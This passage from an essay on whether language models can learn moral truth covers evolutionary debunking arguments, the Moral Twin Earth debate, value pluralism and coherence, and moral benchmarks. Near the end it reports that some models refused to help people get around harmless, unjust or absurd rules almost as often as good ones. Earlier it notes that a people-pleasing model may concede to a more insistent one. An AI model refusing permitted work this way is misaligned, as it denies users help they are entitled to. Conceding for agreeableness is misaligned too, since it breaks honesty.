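A model that learns morality from people would have learned the opposite if people had believed the opposite. Its moral beliefs therefore depend on the moral truth only if people's do. More data of the same kind doesn't change this, just as a thousand photographs of a stopped clock are no better evidence of the time than one. But if people's judgements track moral facts to some extent, a model that copies them can too.

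Training can add influences that have nothing to do with what is right, since annotators reward confidence and flattery, and companies want products that sell. A model's moral beliefs may therefore be more open to debunking than a person's.

A model also has the advantage of being able to compare far more cases than a person can. It might find that people give very different answers to two questions that differ only in how far away a starving child is, and check whether distance matters. This could correct a local error by using judgements that the debunking argument doesn't undermine. If the argument undermines every moral judgement, there are none left to base the correction on.

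Standard training methods don't teach a model when to make such corrections. Dale and Saad observe that a system that learns by imitation would need examples of people responding well to debunking arguments, but experts disagree about what a good response is and have left few examples of any kind. Systems that infer values from behaviour or learn from human ratings need the same examples. They suggest it would be better to train such systems to ask a person before doing anything with high stakes.

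### Replies to the debunkers

Some moral realists accept that evolution shaped our moral beliefs but deny that it would then be a coincidence if those beliefs were true. David Enoch suggests that a third factor connects our beliefs to the moral truth. Natural selection produces creatures that believe survival is good, because the belief helps keep them alive. If survival is in fact at least somewhat good, their belief matches the truth, although neither caused the other.

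The obvious objection is that Enoch starts from a moral belief, that survival is good, when the debunkers are asking what justifies such beliefs. His defenders can answer that everyone has to rely at some point on the kind of belief being questioned. For example, we can't show that our eyesight is reliable without using our eyes, even if only to read instruments.

Other critics charge that the debunking argument proves too much, because natural selection shaped the whole human mind, including our sense of what counts as good evidence. Dale and Saad attribute this objection to Guy Kahane and Selim Berker, among others. Debunkers can reply that beliefs about lions, or about how many lions there are, helped people survive because they were true, but this reply doesn't obviously cover beliefs about infinite sets or about when a belief is justified. The debunking argument itself relies on a belief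 about justification, that we should give up a belief when its source is insensitive to the truth. This is a serious difficulty for the sweeping argument, but narrow arguments largely avoid it because they leave most of our judgements in place.

Street herself responded to her dilemma by giving up realism. She holds that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's attitudes. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about etiquette, because our attitudes settle what good manners are. If morality is similar, a learned valuation could track moral facts by tracking what people would value after suitable reflection, and moral facts would be much like the idealised preferences from Joan's case. A drawback is that if our species had evolved to admire cruelty, and still admired it after reflection, cruelty would have been right.

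Dale and Saad doubt that Street's view, that morality depends on attitudes, escapes debunking completely. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but the belief is a remnant of ancient famines and would disappear if she knew all the facts. The belief is then false by Street's standard, and evidence about its evolutionary origin is evidence against it. Street's view is itself a belief of evolved minds, so a debunker can also ask what justifies it.

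### What the word "good" refers to

A model learns the word "good" from how people use it, so what its moral claims are about depends on what fixes the word's meaning. Definitions don't help much to settle that meaning. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, retells G. E. Moore's argument that any definition leaves a question open. If someone defines "good" as "what we desire to desire", we can still sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good.

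Boyd proposed in 1988 that moral words get their meaning the way "water" does. People were talking about H₂O long before they knew any chemistry, because H₂O was what filled their rivers and cups and led them to use the word. In Boyd's theory, a word refers to a property if the causal connections between them tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of the property. A model wouldn't need a definition of "good" to refer to goodness, as long as it learned from people whose use of the word was causally connected to goodness in this way.

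Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this theory in the early 1990s with a variation on a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ. An Earthling who says "this is water" and a Twin Earthling who says "this isn't water" about the same glass don't disagree, because they are talking about different substances.

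People on Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth use "good" as we do, to decide how to act and whom to blame. But suppose we call an act good if it maximises happiness, and they call it good if it follows a rule they could will everyone to follow. A simple causal theory implies that the two words refer to different properties, so if we say that killing one innocent person to save many is good and they say it isn't, both sides can be right. Horgan and Timmons think this result is clearly wrong, because we would be disagreeing with the Twin Earthlings about what to do.

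Some realists answer that certain properties are *reference magnets*, which are easier to refer to than others. Suppose the Earthlings' use of "good" fits happiness in 90% of cases, the Twin Earthlings' use fits their rule in 90%, and both uses fit a third property, G, in 85%. If fit alone determines reference, the two communities refer to different properties. But if G is a strong enough magnet to make up for the 5-point difference in fit, they both refer to G and really do disagree. Realists want this result, but they still have to explain what makes goodness a magnet.

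Sayre-McCord thinks the comparison with water is misleading. We let chemists decide which substances count as the same kind, but we use moral theory to decide which acts count as the same kind. Two communities may therefore be responding to different natural properties that belong to a single moral kind, and they can disagree about that kind.

Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that Boyd's own theory already deals with the problem, because it requires people's beliefs to get closer to the truth as they go on reasoning. If the two communities would eventually agree, and not by luck, they were very probably referring to the same property all along. If they would never agree, even without bias, something must differ between them. Perhaps the word plays a different role in their lives, or one community started with too many false beliefs or reasons unreliably about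 morality. In each case, it is no longer obvious that they mean the same thing by "good". This is a good defence of Boyd, but it makes the meaning of the word depend on how an unfinished discussion would turn out.

### Two models that use "good" differently

Suppose developers train one model on everything Earthlings have written and another on everything Twin Earthlings have written. A man has promised his dying uncle to spend $10,000 on a gravestone, but he could give the money to a hospital instead. The Earth model classifies the donation as good, and the Twin Earth model classifies it as not good. Each model correctly predicts what its own community would say.

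| View of "good" | Do the models disagree? | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | No | Yes |
| Boyd's theory, as Väyrynen reads it | Yes, if the communities would eventually agree | Only if they would never agree |
| Reference magnets | Yes | No |
| Non-cognitivism | Yes, in attitude | Neither is true or false |

Where the models disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong even though it fits its data perfectly. Testing each model on more text from its own community would never reveal the error. Developers could let the models argue and see whether they come to agree, as Väyrynen's reading of Boyd suggests. But agreement would matter only if it came from good reasoning, and a model that has learned to please people might concede because the other one is more insistent.

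### Filling gaps by coherence

Models also learn facts from text that contains gaps and errors. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that they can overcome this because true things fit together in a web that lies don't fit into. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, asks whether that holds for values.

He illustrates the idea with a noughts-and-crosses grid that contains a single cross, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose someone knows that there is exactly one cross, that it isn't in the top or bottom row, and that it isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row. She can work out that it isn't in the right-hand column. Coherence also exposes errors. A detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story will probably find that it conflicts with something he knows for certain.

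Queloz draws on value pluralism to argue that values don't fit together the way facts do. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that they often conflict, and that no common unit or general rule settles the conflicts. When two factual beliefs conflict, at least one of them is wrong, but when honesty requires you to tell a friend a hurtful truth and kindness requires you not to, perhaps neither requirement is a mistake. You may decide that honesty matters more this time and still regret the hurt, and you may owe your friend an apology. A model that removed such conflicts would distort the values it was supposed to learn.

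Some moral theories reject this. Utilitarians think there is only one basic value, so apparent conflicts between values can be settled by comparing amounts of it. Kantians argue that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if you can't do both of two things, they can't both be your duty. If either theory is right, moral truths form a consistent system. But a model couldn't use that consistency to fill gaps without first knowing which theory is right, and a theory's tidiness is poor evidence for it if the pluralists are even partly right.

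Pluralism also leaves more room for coherence than Queloz's examples suggest. "It would be honest" and "it would be unkind" don't contradict each other, any more than "it is heavy" and "it is small" do. Suppose a model knows only that a moderate lie is right when it spares someone moderate hurt, and that a serious lie isn't. If a worse lie always counts more against lying, and greater hurt counts more in favour, the model can fill in much of the table:

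| | Spares slight hurt | Spares moderate hurt | Spares severe hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lie | Open | Right (inferred) | Right (inferred) |
| Moderate lie | Open | Right (known) | Right (inferred) |
| Serious lie | Wrong (inferred) | Wrong (known) | Open |

Two judgements settle six of the nine cases. The other three depend on how much honesty matters compared with kindness, which coherence can't determine. Some pluralists would even reject the assumption behind the table, because they think a consideration can count for an act in one situation and against it in another.

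Some experimental evidence also suggests that Queloz's claim is too strong for everyday judgements of right and wrong, though it may well be correct for hard choices between values. Alizadeh and colleagues' algorithm labelled moral claims by coherence alone, and its labels mostly agreed with people's. Small models did much less well at comparing pleasant experiences, which also requires weighing. Agreement with people doesn't show that the labels are morally true.

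### Moral tests without an answer key

To find out whether a model had reached the moral truth, testers would need to know the right answers. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that there can't be a test of how ethical a system is. They discuss the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash should spare, for example, young or old people, or people of higher or lower social status. Researchers could score a car's software by how often it agrees with the visitors, but the score would show only whether it matches popular opinion, which could be wrong.

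LaCroix and Luccioni argue that any such test assumes that moral facts exist and that the testers know them, which philosophers have not established. They add that philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between principles, so a dilemma isn't supposed to have a correct answer. Even if moral realism is true, they think a test would fail, because no test can cover the world's endless rare situations. They recommend talking about a system's values instead of its ethics, since this forces developers to state whose values they mean.

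The criticism of surveys is right, but "impossible" goes too far. A driving test can't cover every situation either, but it still keeps some bad drivers off the road. Street's view provides right answers, as realism does. People with very different theories of morality would all mark down a model that recommended torturing a child for fun. A test made up of such cases could catch terrible systems, though it couldn't show that a system was right about anything that thoughtful people dispute.

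### Judging the reasoning

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models, and found that 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowdworkers. All but one assessed the models' verdicts, while only 27 assessed the quality of their reasoning.

Combining people's opinions into one answer key can also produce contradictions. Suppose three annotators agree that a doctor should tell a patient bad news if and only if she has asked for it and it won't harm her. Ann thinks that both conditions hold, Bo thinks that only the first does, and Cy thinks that only the second does. A majority believes that she asked, and a majority believes that the news won't harm her, but Bo and Cy, who are also a majority, oppose telling her.

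Snoswell and colleagues would instead expect a model to be reasonable, as we expect one another to be. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should have adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. None of the 69 papers had checked whether the reasons a model gave had actually led to its verdict.

*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes what Lazar's group found when it tried this approach in 2025 and 2026. MoReBench, a test created by other researchers, uses detailed marking schemes that philosophers wrote for analyses of moral cases. The best models scored 60% to 70%. When Lazar's group had models write the marking schemes as well, scores rose to as much as 89%. This might only reflect a bias in models toward what other models write. But scores also rose when the group removed ambiguities from the philosophers'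 schemes, which supports Lazar's view that the original test had underrated the models.

The models did less well at making consistent judgements. Lazar's group took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' experiment and wrote seven versions of each, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the last. A coherent model should choose stronger versions more often when the alternative stays the same. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, compared with 10% for a model without assistant training. In another experiment, the group asked models to help people get around unjust or absurd rules when this would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused almost as often as they did when the rule was good.

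Good reasoning can support a false moral conclusion, so a model could earn high marks for defending one carefully. Requiring verdicts to fall within an acceptable range excludes the worst conclusions, but somebody has to decide what is acceptable. In Virginia in 1800, many respectable people would have placed the immediate abolition of slavery outside the range. Snoswell and colleagues designed the reasonableness standard for people who must live together without agreeing about morality. It suits that purpose, but it can't establish whether their society has made a moral mistake.

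### If all the models agreed

Lazar asks, without answering, whether agreement between models that different developers trained in different ways would tell us anything about the basis of morality. That depends on how the models came to agree. Suppose a moral claim is as likely to be true as false, and each of ten models judges such claims correctly 70% of the time. If they judge independently and all ten accept the claim, the odds that it is true are about 4,800 to 1. If all ten learned their answer from the same source, which is right 70% of the time, the odds are only 7 to 3, the same as if a single model had accepted it. If the source is no better than chance, as the debunkers fear, the agreement is no evidence that the claim is true.

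Today's models share so much of their training that ten of them are much closer to ten copies of one source than to ten independent sources. Models that learned from societies with opposite moral views would be more independent.

Agreement between models would be most informative if they agreed on something that nearly everyone in the training data rejected. Suppose developers trained several models only on texts from slaveholding societies, left out every writer who condemned slavery, and gave the models no hint of what they hoped to find. If the models all concluded that slavery was wrong and gave reasons that hold up, they would not have been copying the majority. A realist like Boyd would expect this, since he thinks moral beliefs approach the truth as people reason without bias. Street could expect it too, because the same texts would express mercy, fairness and the wish not to be enslaved,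 and the models might have worked out what those attitudes imply. The Virginian voters would then have been wrong by standards that most of them already held, whether or not there are moral facts beyond anyone's attitudes.
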